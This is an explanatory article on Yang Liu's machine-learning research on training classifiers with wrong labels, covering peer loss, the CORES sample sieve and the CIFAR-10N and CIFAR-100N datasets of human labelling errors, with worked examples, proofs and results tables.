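# Yang Liu's research on learning with noisy labels: peer loss, CORES and CIFAR-N

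## How can a classifier learn from wrong labels when nobody knows how many are wrong?

Learning with noisy labels is the branch of machine learning that deals with training data in which some labels are wrong. Yang Liu, an associate professor of computer science and engineering on UC Santa Cruz's 2026–27 faculty list, focuses on learning from noisy data, according to a UC Santa Cruz biography. He and his colleagues developed two training methods, peer loss (2020) and CORES (2021), and collected the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N datasets of real human labelling mistakes (2022). He later turned to errors in the data that developers use to align language models.

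Peer loss came first. Liu and Guo (2020) proposed it in *Peer Loss Functions* because the established methods for handling wrong labels require knowing how often the labels are wrong, which people who train models usually don't know.

### Labels, losses and noise rates

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input, such as a medical scan, with a label that names its class. A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is small if the prediction fits the label, and training adjusts the model to lower the average. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. A model that is confidently right about a mislabelled example therefore has a high loss, and a flexible network can reduce it by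 memorising the wrong label.

Take a hospital with equal numbers of diseased (positive, +1) and healthy (negative, −1) scans. Its annotators overlook the disease in 60% of the positive scans and never raise a false alarm. Write Y for the clean label, the one that counts as true, and Ỹ for the label that the annotators recorded. The noise rate of a class is the probability that they record its members wrongly:

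e₊₁ = P(Ỹ = −1 | Y = +1) = 0.6

e₋₁ = P(Ỹ = +1 | Y = −1) = 0

The transition matrix sets out the same information, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label.

| True class | Recorded negative | Recorded positive |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Using one matrix for all scans relies on the strong assumption that the noise is class-dependent, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Annotators would then miss a large tumour as often as a faint one. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake varies between examples, for instance with their difficulty.

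A classifier's plain error is the share of scans on which it disagrees with the recorded label. A perfect classifier disagrees on every positive that the annotators overlooked, which is 60% of the positive half of the scans, or 0.30. A useless classifier that labels every scan negative disagrees only on the positives they caught, which is 40% of that half, or 0.20. The useless classifier therefore has the lower error on the noisy labels. More scans from the same annotators would not help, since these figures already assume an unlimited supply.

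### Corrections that need the noise rates

Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, dealt with this by changing the loss. Let ℓ(t, y) be the ordinary loss of a prediction t against a label y. Their corrected loss is

for a recorded positive: [(1 − e₋₁) ℓ(t, +1) − e₊₁ ℓ(t, −1)] / (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − e₊₁) ℓ(t, −1) − e₋₁ ℓ(t, +1)] / (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁)

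The corrected loss, averaged over the mistakes annotators might make on an example, equals the ordinary loss against the clean label. On the hospital's scans, it is 0 for the perfect classifier and 0.50 for the classifier that always predicts negative, which are their true error rates.

But the formula requires both noise rates. Suppose the hospital guesses that its annotators miss 10% of positives, when they really miss 60%. The corrected loss is then about 0.28 for the perfect classifier and 0.22 for "always negative", so the hospital picks the wrong one. To estimate the rates properly, it would need clean labels, several independent labels for each scan, or further assumptions about the data. Any error in the estimate would still affect the trained model. Some earlier methods, called symmetric losses, don't need the rates, but their main guarantees cover the case where both classes have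 the same noise rate. Liu and Guo wanted a method that handled unequal rates without having to estimate them.

### Paying for honest reports without checking them

The idea for peer loss came from peer prediction, a set of methods for rewarding honest reports by comparing them with other people's reports when nobody can check the truth. Liu was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard from 2016 to 2018, hosted by Yiling Chen, according to an IEEE biography. He and Chen had published on peer prediction together before the peer loss paper, and she is thanked in that paper for early discussions.

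The simplest scheme rewards people for agreeing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes this "output agreement" as scoring a person by the number of questions on which they match someone else. Its weakness is that if most reports in the hospital are negative, an annotator who always writes "negative" without opening a scan will match colleagues most of the time, perhaps more often than a careful annotator would.

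Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser designed a better payment rule in 2005. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), it was the first to make truth-telling a strict equilibrium without verification, meaning that each participant does strictly best by reporting honestly if the others do. But the designer had to know in advance how the participants' observations were related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) loosened that requirement for yes-or-no questions by having each person answer many of them. Shnayder, Agarwal, Frongillo and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two possible answers in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), and called the result the correlated agreement mechanism.

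Correlated agreement starts from a table, Δ, that compares how often two answers occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

Δ(a, b) = P(A reports a and B reports b) − P(A reports a) × P(B reports b)

Let M(a, b) be 1 where this difference is positive and 0 elsewhere. The mechanism scores A's report on a task by taking M for A's and B's reports on that task, then subtracting M for A's report on a second task and B's report on a third. A lazy annotator who writes "negative" every time has an expected score of zero, because both terms have the same expected value. An annotator who looks at the scans agrees with a colleague more often on the same scan than on two unrelated ones, so their expected score is positive.

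Shnayder and colleagues proved a property they call informed truthfulness, which means that no combination of strategies pays more in equilibrium than honest reporting, and any strategy that skips the effort of looking pays strictly less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that to guarantee this, the designer needs to know only the signs in Δ, which show whether each pair of answers occurs together more or less often than chance, and not the sizes of the correlations. Liu and Guo needed this feature because the sizes depend on the noise rates.

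### The classifier as an agent

Liu and Guo treated the classifier as an agent whose predictions are reports to be scored, and the noisy labels as reports from a second, unreliable agent. Scoring agents without access to the truth and training a classifier without access to the true labels both need a score that is best when the first agent's reports are as accurate as possible.

What remains is to find the signs in Δ. Let p be the share of positives, and let e*₊₁ and e*₋₁ be the error rates of the best possible classifier on the two classes. For matching answers, Liu and Guo's calculation gives

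Δ = p(1 − p)(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁)(1 − e*₋₁ − e*₊₁)

and for differing answers the same quantity with a minus sign. In their example 60% of cases are positive, the noise rates are 0.3 and 0.4, and the best classifier errs on 20% of negatives and 30% of positives. The product is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.036. Other noise rates would change the number, but matching answers have a positive sign whenever e₋₁ + e₊₁ is below 1. (The best classifier's own error rates also add up to less than 1, since otherwise one could improve it by reversing its answers.) So M simply records whether prediction and label agree.

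Turning the reward into a loss, and allowing any loss ℓ in place of plain disagreement, gives peer loss:

ℓ_peer(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) = ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) − ℓ(f(xₙ₁), ỹₙ₂)

Here f is the classifier, and n₁ and n₂ are two different examples drawn at random. The first term is the usual loss on an input and its recorded label. The second is the loss on the input of one random example and the recorded label of the other. The formula does not include a noise rate.

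On the hospital's scans, with plain error as ℓ, "always negative" has a first term of 0.20. Its second term is also 0.20, because a randomly chosen label has a 20% chance of being positive, so its peer loss is 0. The perfect classifier has a first term of 0.30. It calls half the scans positive, so it disagrees with a randomly chosen label half the time, and its peer loss is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. Lower is better, so the perfect classifier now scores better than "always negative".

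For any given scan, expected peer loss is lowest for the label that annotators give to such scans more often than they give it to scans in general. They mark 20% of all scans positive but 40% of the diseased ones, so for a diseased scan expected peer loss is lowest for "positive", even though annotators mark most diseased scans negative.

### Why the noise cancels

The central result, Lemma 2 of the paper, generalises the example. For any classifier f and any loss ℓ, the expected peer loss on noisy data is (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) times the expected peer loss on clean data.

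Start with the first term. If the true class is negative, annotators record it correctly with probability 1 − e₋₁, so the expected loss is

(1 − e₋₁) ℓ(f, −1) + e₋₁ ℓ(f, +1)

Since 1 − e₋₁ equals (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) + e₊₁, one can rewrite this as

(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) ℓ(f, −1) + [e₊₁ ℓ(f, −1) + e₋₁ ℓ(f, +1)]

The same step for a truly positive example gives (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) ℓ(f, +1) plus the very same bracket. Averaged over all examples, the first term is therefore

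(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) × (expected loss on clean labels) + B

where B is the average of the bracket. B is the damage that the noise does. It depends on what the classifier predicts and has no connection with the true labels, and in the hospital it is what makes "always negative" look good.

In the second term, the label comes from a different example and has nothing to do with the input. All that matters is how often each label occurs:

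P(Ỹ = +1) = (1 − e₊₁)p + e₋₁(1 − p) = (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁)p + e₋₁

P(Ỹ = −1) = (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁)(1 − p) + e₊₁

Weight ℓ(f, +1) and ℓ(f, −1) by these two probabilities, and the second term becomes

(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) × (expected loss on mismatched clean labels) + B

Subtracting removes B and leaves the lemma. In the hospital example, the perfect classifier's peer loss on clean labels is 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, and multiplying by 1 − 0.6 gives the −0.20 found above. Noise shrinks every classifier's peer loss by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

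### How much one still has to know

By the lemma, minimising peer loss on noisy labels is as good as minimising it on clean ones. When the classes are balanced, though not necessarily otherwise, this also minimises the number of mistakes. Any classifier then disagrees with a mismatched clean label exactly half the time, so the clean peer loss is the true error minus 0.5, and the same classifier minimises both. The claim that peer loss needs no noise rates therefore holds exactly for balanced classes.

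With unbalanced classes it does not. Let R₊₁ be the share of true positives that a classifier gets wrong and R₋₁ the share of true negatives. Liu and Guo show that expected peer loss, with plain error as ℓ, equals

2(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) p(1 − p)(R₋₁ + R₊₁ − 1)

so minimising it means minimising the sum of the two class error rates. Overall error is pR₊₁ + (1 − p)R₋₁, which weights each class by its size. Suppose that only 10% of scans are positive. A classifier that misses half of them and raises no false alarms has an overall error of 5% and a sum of 0.5. One that errs on 10% of each class has an overall error of 10% and a sum of 0.2, and peer loss ranks it first. For disease screening that may well be the better choice, but it is a different goal from accuracy. Liu and Guo prove that the cost in accuracy is at most the difference between the two classes' shares. For a 60/40 split this guarantees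 a loss of no more than 20 percentage points, and for a 90/10 split the bound is too loose to be of any use.

Their remedy is to multiply the second term by a weight α. The value that restores the guarantee is

α* = 1 − (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) × δ / δ̃

where δ is the share of true positives minus the share of true negatives, and δ̃ is the same difference among recorded labels. So the noise rates are back, along with the true class balance. Liu and Guo acknowledge that α* requires some knowledge of the rates, and in their experiments they tune α on held-out data that still has noisy labels. That is a reasonable thing to try, though a validation score from noisy labels can mislead in just the way that plain error did in the hospital.

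They also suggest balancing the data first. A researcher who has added the noise to a clean dataset can do that because the true labels are known, but the hospital sees only recorded labels. If it resampled its balanced set of scans until half of the recorded labels were positive, about 69% of the scans would truly be positive.

The proof needs two further assumptions. The first is that the noise is class-dependent, because the bracketed term cancels only if it is the same for every input. Peer loss under instance-dependent noise needs a separate analysis. The second is that e₋₁ + e₊₁ is below 1. The user doesn't need to know the individual noise rates, only that their sum is below this limit. At exactly 1 the recorded labels carry no information, and above 1 the factor turns negative, so training would favor the worst classifier.

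Heavy noise also has a price in data. With probability at least 1 − η, the error of the classifier trained with α* on N examples exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

(1 + α*) / (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) × √(2 log(2/η) / N)

Noise shrinks the differences between classifiers but not the random variation in a finite sample. Because the guarantee depends on the square root of N, halving 1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁ quadruples the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. In the hospital example, where this factor is 0.4 and α* is 1, the guarantee requires a little over six times as many scans as with clean labels.

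These guarantees apply to classification error, which is hard to minimise directly, so in practice people train with a loss such as cross-entropy. The lemma still holds, but low peer loss implies few mistakes only under extra conditions. Liu and Guo's sample bound for general losses also assumes that the loss has a maximum, and cross-entropy has none. Because peer loss subtracts a cross-entropy term, a network can lower the total without limit by becoming ever more confident.

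### The original experiments

Liu and Guo tested peer loss on ten datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables of data. They flipped training labels at chosen rates, trained a two-layer neural network, and measured accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over 8 random seeds. The comparison methods included the same network trained with ordinary cross-entropy, a symmetric loss, DMI (an information-theoretic loss published by Xu and colleagues in 2019), and the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues. The corrected loss was given the true noise rates, which are rarely known in practice.

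| Dataset (e₋₁ / e₊₁) | Classes | Peer loss | Corrected loss, true rates | Symmetric loss | DMI | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice (0.4 / 0.4) | balanced | 0.819 | 0.754 | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.626 |
| Twonorm (0.2 / 0.4) | balanced | 0.976 | 0.919 | 0.959 | 0.966 | 0.911 |
| Waveform (0.2 / 0.4) | balanced | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.828 | 0.835 | 0.810 |
| Diabetes (0.4 / 0.4) | unbalanced | 0.651 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.633 | 0.583 |
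| Image (0.2 / 0.4) | unbalanced | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.860 | 0.599 |

Peer loss had its best result on Splice, where, with 40% of the labels in each class wrong, it beat the corrected loss by more than six points and ordinary training by nineteen. The corrected loss is right on average, so peer loss's advantage over it must come from how the losses behave with limited data and a real network, which the lemma doesn't address. Liu and Guo's training curves for Splice show that peer loss kept the network from overfitting to the wrong labels, which may be part of the explanation.

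Image is the clearest defeat, almost 19 points behind DMI. The dataset has 1,320 positives and 990 negatives, a mild imbalance, but at these noise rates the positive majority becomes a minority among the recorded labels. The formula for α* then gives about 1.4, well above the standard weight of 1. Liu and Guo don't report which value their tuning chose, so one cannot tell whether a poor α caused the result. With the classes balanced and the same noise rates, peer loss reached 0.836 on Image, close to DMI's 0.845. (The Image figures at rates of 0.1 and 0.3 are best taken from the paper's appendix, as the main text prints those of another dataset, Thyroid, in their place.)

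They also ran a preliminary test with more than two classes, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They changed each label, with a fixed probability, to one of the other nine, chosen at random. When that probability was 20%, peer loss reached an accuracy of 87.72%, against 86.67% for cross-entropy and 85.11% for DMI. At 40%, the figures were 83.81%, 82.09% and 81.67%.

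The gains are small, and the setting suits the theory. The paper extends the lemma to several classes, for plain error, provided each wrong label is equally likely whatever the true class. Uniform flipping meets that condition, but an annotator who mistakes cats for dogs more often than trucks for dogs breaks it. *On peer loss*, a UC Santa Cruz thesis on the method, says the extension to many classes "remains unclear". The experiments could not show whether the advantage holds for human labeling mistakes, since Liu and Guo had introduced every known mistake at random, at rates they chose.

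## What changes when hard examples are mislabelled more often?

The proof for peer loss assumes that annotators mislabel hard examples as often as easy ones of the same class, for example that they miss a faint tumour as often as a large one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that, in practice, harder and more ambiguous inputs are more likely to get wrong labels. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) used a hypothesis test to argue that real-world label noise is unlikely to depend on the true class alone.

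### Where the peer loss proof fails

Suppose that half of the hospital's diseased scans show clear tumours, which annotators miss 30% of the time, and half show faint ones, which they miss 90% of the time. They still miss 60% overall and mark 20% of all scans positive. But they mark only 10% of the faint tumours positive, which is below the 20% for all scans, so predicting "negative" on those scans gives the lowest expected peer loss. With plain error as the loss, the perfect classifier still has a peer loss of −0.20. A classifier that finds every clear tumour but misses every faint one, and so misses half of the diseased scans, has a better (lower) peer loss of 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25.

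In the first term of peer loss, each input's own noise rates multiply its own loss, but only the average rates enter the second. If the rates vary with the input, B, the damage from the noise, therefore differs between the two terms, and the difference stays in the loss. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2020), in *A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, worked out what is left over. With plain error, expected peer loss on noisy data equals

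(1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁) × (expected peer loss on clean data)
+ Cov(1 − e₊₁(X) − e₋₁(X), wrong prediction)
+ Cov(e₊₁(X) − e₋₁(X), positive prediction)

where e₊₁(X) and e₋₁(X) are the noise rates for a particular input X. The first covariance makes errors on well-labelled inputs cost more than errors on badly labelled ones, so hard examples count for less in training. The second raises the loss of a classifier that predicts "positive" where annotators tend to miss positives, as they do with faint tumours.

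With balanced classes, Zhu and colleagues show that the classifier that minimises peer loss has an error of at most 2(ε₊ + ε₋) / (1 − e₋₁ − e₊₁), where e₋₁ and e₊₁ are the mean noise rates for the two classes, and ε₋ and ε₊ are the average distances of the noise rates from those means. If both rates average 20% and lie 5 points from that average on average, the bound is 33%, so even modest variation in the noise rates leaves a weak guarantee.

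We could subtract the covariances if we knew the noise rates for every input. But De Cheng, Tongliang Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, point out that noisy data alone do not determine a separate transition matrix for each input. Estimating these matrices requires a further assumption, such as theirs that similar inputs have similar matrices.

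### Why a low loss is a poor guide

Sample selection methods train mainly on examples with a low loss, without using noise rates. They rely on the fact that networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so wrong labels have a high loss early on. This signal is less reliable when hard examples are mislabelled more often. If most scans with a faint tumour are labelled "negative", a scan with the correct label has a high loss and one with the wrong label has a low loss. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, says that selection methods generally cope with instance-dependent noise but can perform considerably worse when they confuse true and false labels.

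*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) gives an example from DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, with 20% simulated instance-dependent noise. Under Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss examples for each other, correctly labelled images in the largest class had much lower losses than mislabelled ones. In two of the smaller classes, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images. Another method, DISC, kept almost every correctly labelled image in the largest class but, early in training, discarded every correctly labelled image in one small class.

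### Rare examples

In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) studied how memorising wrong labels affects a network's predictions on common and rare examples. He treats very similar inputs as one input that appears l times among n training examples, with l separately recorded labels. A network that memorises these labels predicts each one as often as annotators recorded it. The resulting error grows roughly with (l/n)² times the noise rate, so mistakes on common examples do more damage, though they are also easier to repair.

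A scan might appear three times, with a 30% chance of a wrong label each time. If one label is wrong, the memorising network errs 33% of the time, and the corrected loss of Natarajan and colleagues reduces this to 8%. If two labels are wrong, the correction raises the error rate from 67% to 92%. In both cases it moves the network's predictions towards the majority label. With balanced classes and equal noise rates, peer loss pushes the network to predict the majority label every time. At this noise rate, the majority label is wrong for 22% of scans with three labels, but for less than 2% of scans with 25.

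Liu proves general versions of this for both methods. For peer loss he assumes class-dependent noise, so the trouble with rare examples arises even where the original lemma holds, because there are too few labels to average over. He also finds a gap in the earlier guarantees. They assume that, given the true class, a classifier's predictions are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, which is doubtful for a network that has memorised those mistakes.

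Liu worries that rare examples may come from historically disadvantaged groups, who appear less often in the data. A method could then improve overall accuracy while making predictions for such a group worse. His argument is mathematical, and he does not measure the effect on any actual group, though the skin-image results show something similar for rare classes. He recommends collecting several labels for rare examples instead of dropping them, and suspects that methods that remove suspicious labels will also fail on these examples.

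### From peer loss to CORES

CORES, short for Confidence Regularized Sample Sieve, is such a method. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, developed it with Liu and published it at the ICLR conference in 2021. They began with the second term of peer loss, which pairs a random input with a random label. On average every input appears there equally often, so one can replace the random draws with their average:

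ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) − Σⱼ P(Ỹ = j) ℓ(f(xₙ), j)

P(Ỹ = j) is the share of recorded labels that name class j, which anyone can count.

The subtracted term rewards confident predictions. An example might have the first of three labels that annotators record equally often. If the model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their cross-entropy losses are 0.357, 1.609 and 2.303, with an average of 1.423. Subtracting this average from the first class's loss gives 0.357 − 1.423 = −1.07. If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the result is 0.02 − 3.08 = −3.06. Most of the improvement comes from giving the other two classes less probability. A network that memorises a mixture of right and wrong labels for similar images has to spread its probability between those labels, so rewarding confidence discourages memorisation.

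Cheng and colleagues multiply the subtracted term by an adjustable weight β and call the result a confidence regulariser. Setting β = 1 gives averaged peer loss. Liu and Guo had already weighted the same term by α to handle unbalanced classes.

### The sieve

Training alternates between two steps. The network trains on the examples currently kept, using the regularised loss. The sieve then tests every example, including those it rejected earlier, and keeps an example if its regularised loss is below a threshold. The threshold is the average loss the example would have over all K possible labels, plus the regulariser. As the regulariser is on both sides, it cancels, and the rule becomes

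keep example n if ℓ(f(xₙ), ỹₙ) < (1/K) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xₙ), j)

With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 1.423. The example is kept if its recorded label is the first class (a loss of 0.357) and removed if it is the second (1.609) or the third (2.303). The regulariser still affects the outcome because it shapes the predictions the rule uses. In the CIFAR experiments, the network trained with ordinary cross-entropy for ten passes through the data. β then rose from 0 to 2 over the next thirty passes, and the sieve started at the thirtieth pass.

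Cheng and colleagues prove that the sieve never rejects a correct label if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, the probability from random guessing. There is no matching guarantee for wrong labels, which the sieve removes completely only if the model is confident as well as right. For example, suppose the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the first is correct. An example wrongly labelled as the second class has a loss of 0.94, which is below the threshold of 2.02, so the sieve keeps it.

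### When training on noisy labels matches training on clean ones

The main theorem splits the expected regularised loss on noisy data into three parts. The first is the ordinary loss on clean labels, scaled down by the noise. The second gives extra weight to classes that annotators label more reliably. The third, the only part that contains β, covers the effects of wrong labels and uneven noise rates. For each input and each wrong label, it has a weight equal to the chance that annotators record that label, minus β times the label's overall frequency. A positive weight pulls the network towards the wrong label, and a large enough β makes the weight negative.

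A further theorem gives a range of β for which minimising the regularised loss on noisy data is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy on clean data. For every input and every wrong label, β must be at least the chance of the input receiving that label, divided by the label's overall frequency. β must also be at least the amount by which any input's chance of a correct label exceeds its class average, divided by that label's overall frequency. The upper limit matters when annotators record some labels more often than others, because the regulariser discourages common labels most and can end up discouraging correct ones. If annotators missed 10% of clear tumours and 40% of faint ones, β could be anywhere from 0.64 to 4.

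The theorem assumes that each input has one right label, which is reasonable for most CIFAR photographs but less so for a scan on which specialists disagree. It also assumes that, for every input, annotators record the right label more often than any other single label. This condition is stricter than the one peer loss needs, and the original hospital doesn't meet it because its annotators miss 60% of positives. In the version with 30% and 90% miss rates, and with plain error as the loss, the perfect classifier would score best at β = 1.5. But at β = 1 the classifier that misses faint tumours would score best, and at β = 2 the one that calls every scan positive would. The hospital could not work out the right value of β from its recorded labels.

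Even when the correct label is always the most likely one, a valid β may not exist. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when inputs have extreme noise, and they suggest removing those inputs. They also assume unlimited model capacity and enough data. Zhu and colleagues add that a real network may not reach the theoretical optimum because the loss is hard to minimise.

The 60% noise experiments probably fall outside the theorem too. With ten equally common labels and β = 2, the theorem requires each image to have at most a 20% chance of any particular wrong label. The noise generator gives each image around a 60% chance of error and divides it among the wrong labels according to random scores computed from the pixels. These scores can differ widely, so a single wrong label can receive most of the 60% and become more likely than the correct one.

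Without such assumptions, theoretical results suggest there is little room to improve on ordinary training in the worst case. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) proves that minimising error on the noisy labels achieves the best possible worst-case bound in terms of the noise level. *Label Noise* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a finer analysis. Because these results concern the worst case, CORES can still do better than ordinary training on particular datasets.

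### Results under simulated noise

Cheng and colleagues tested CORES on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They also tested a version that ignores the labels of rejected images but still uses the images for consistency training, which teaches the network to make the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test labels at two rates of instance-dependent noise.

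| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.16 | 44.64 | 58.72 | 25.29 |
| Co-teaching | 88.66 | 34.61 | 43.03 | 7.07 |
| Peer loss | 89.33 | 73.73 | 59.92 | 33.61 |
| CORES | 89.50 | 79.66 | 61.25 | 37.85 |
| CORES with consistency training | 95.42 | 85.53 | 72.91 | 63.08 |

Peer loss does well on CIFAR-10 at 60% noise, even though its proof fails, and CORES scores six points higher. The full method, which adds consistency training to CORES, beats cross-entropy there by 41 points, of which consistency training contributes only six. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, it contributes 25 of 38. The other methods in the table did not use consistency training, so it is fairer to compare them with plain CORES.

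The cross-entropy figure of 44.64 may also overstate CORES's advantage. Zhu and colleagues ran the 60% test on CIFAR-10 five times and got averages of 59.75 for cross-entropy, 74.53 for peer loss and 77.68 for CORES. That reduces CORES's gain over cross-entropy from 35 points to 18. They used the best accuracy each run reached on the clean test set. This may explain the difference, because cross-entropy's score would then leave out the accuracy lost late in training, when the model memorises wrong labels. They also used CORES's sieve to estimate the covariance terms and subtract them from the loss, which raised accuracy to 79.82.

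Cheng and colleagues measured each component's contribution only under simpler kinds of noise. When 60% of CIFAR-10 labels were flipped uniformly, the sieve alone raised accuracy from 74.63% to 78.36%. Adding the regulariser brought it to 82.10%, and adding consistency training brought it to 89.78%.

The CORES paper also reports results on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing images with real labelling errors, where about 62% of the labels are correct. CORES reached 73.24% accuracy, against 68.94% for cross-entropy and 72.46% for DMI. The test didn't use consistency training, but some of the gain may have come from mixup, which trains on blends of two images. The paper notes that the dataset violates its assumption about the most likely label, because of confusion between "Knitwear" and "Sweater".

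## Do real human labelling mistakes look like the ones researchers simulate?

Researchers had tested peer loss, CORES and most rival methods mainly on synthetic noise. When researchers flip correct labels themselves, they can check results against the clean labels, which datasets with real mistakes rarely include. The 38% noise rate of Clothing1M is an estimate from a human-checked subset, and nobody knows which of the other labels are wrong. An earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, has clean labels and about 51 human labels per image, but it covers only the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Its creators also removed participants who did badly on easy images, and only about 5% of its labels are wrong.

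In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected new human labels for the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which already had clean labels. Liu was the corresponding author, and the paper appeared at ICLR in 2022. The resulting datasets are called CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, or collectively CIFAR-N.

### Collecting the mistakes

Wei and colleagues had three different workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Each task had ten images, paid 3 cents and had a two-minute limit. Workers took 47 seconds on average, or less than five seconds per image. In all, 747 people took part, and those who did at least seven tasks shared a $200 bonus. The researchers rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, but they never used the clean labels to approve or reject anyone, because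 filtering by accuracy would have changed the noise they wanted to study.

Each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 images received a label from one worker. In a pilot, choosing among 100 classes took five to six minutes per image, so workers first picked one of 20 groups, such as "fish" or "trees", and then one of the four to six classes in that group, each shown with an example picture.

| Label set | Rule | Wrong labels |
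|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | majority vote of the three workers (a random pick if all differ) | 9.03% |
| CIFAR-10N Random 1, 2 and 3 | the first, second or third label submitted | 17.23%, 18.12%, 17.64% |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | a wrong label if any worker gave one, otherwise the clean label | 40.21% |
| CIFAR-100N fine | the worker's choice among 100 classes | 40.20% |
| CIFAR-100N coarse | the worker's choice among 20 groups | 25.60% |

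The Random sets resemble what a project would get by paying one worker per image, and Aggregate resembles what it would get by paying three. No normal project would produce Worst, because building it requires the clean labels. If two workers correctly call an image a cat and the third calls it a dog, Worst records "dog". Human workers made all the mistakes in Worst, but they are more than twice as frequent as in any Random set.

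The noise also depended on who did the labelling. Wei and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 images into ten batches at random, so the batches should have been about equally hard, but the share of wrong labels in the Worst label set was 30% in one batch and 59% in another. They suspect that more workers submitted careless or malicious answers in the noisiest batch. The noise models behind peer loss and CORES have no term for differences between workers.

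### What the workers got wrong

Workers mostly confused classes that look alike in a picture 32 pixels wide. They often mixed up trucks and automobiles, and they swapped the labels of about 20% of the snake and worm images. In CIFAR-100N, about 36% of the wrong labels were for another class in the same group as the correct one. Many of the other wrong labels are also understandable, because classes that look alike, such as snakes and worms, can belong to different groups.

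Workers also favoured some labels. Every class has the same number of images, but workers chose "automobile" more often than "truck" and "horse" more often than "deer". In CIFAR-100N, where each class has 500 images, they chose "man" more than 750 times and "streetcar" about 200 times. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was a wrong one. This conflicts with the CORES theorem's assumption that every image's most likely label is the right one, because the right label would then also be the most likely one for each class as a whole.

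Some labels counted as mistakes correctly describe something else in the picture. Several CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, show a man holding a flatfish. The clean label is "flatfish", but workers tend to answer "man". Wei and colleagues say such cases are not negligible but don't report how many there are, so the 40.20% noise rate overstates the share of plainly wrong labels by an unknown amount.

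The clean labels may contain errors as well. The makers of CIFAR searched the web for each class name and paid students to reject pictures that didn't fit, and Wei and colleagues treat the result as free of noise. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) noticed in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* that some of the "deer" that workers mislabelled look like moose. The three workers agreed on 60.27% of the CIFAR-10 images, but all three matched the clean label on only 59.79%. On the other 0.48%, or about 240 images, they agreed on a different label, and in some of those cases they may well be right.

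### Does the noise depend on the image?

Confusion between similar classes doesn't make the noise instance-dependent if every truck has the same high chance of being labelled "automobile". Three labels per image are too few to estimate that chance for each image, so Wei and colleagues grouped similar images. They used the internal features of a network trained on clean labels to divide each class into five clusters, then counted how often workers gave each label within a cluster. The clusters of deer, for example, had visibly different error patterns.

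To test this formally, they generated class-dependent synthetic noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels. For each cluster they calculated

d = Σⱼ (share of human labels that name class j − share of synthetic labels that name class j)²

Wei and colleagues also needed to know how large such distances are when there is no real difference, so they altered the images slightly, clustered them again, and measured the distance between the old and new patterns of synthetic labels. If the human noise depended only on the class, the two kinds of distance should be about equal. They repeated the procedure ten times with different random alterations, and a t-test gave p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, so they concluded that the noise depends on the image.

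That p-value is far too small to take literally. Ten repeats with 50 clusters give 500 distances of each kind, and the t-test treats them as independent, but every repeat reuses the same 50,000 images and human labels. More repeats would therefore shrink p without adding evidence about the workers. The baseline may also be too low. From the description, the old and new synthetic patterns appear to share one set of simulated labels, in which case they would differ less than two separate draws of the same noise. The p-value also doesn't measure how strongly the noise depends on the image.

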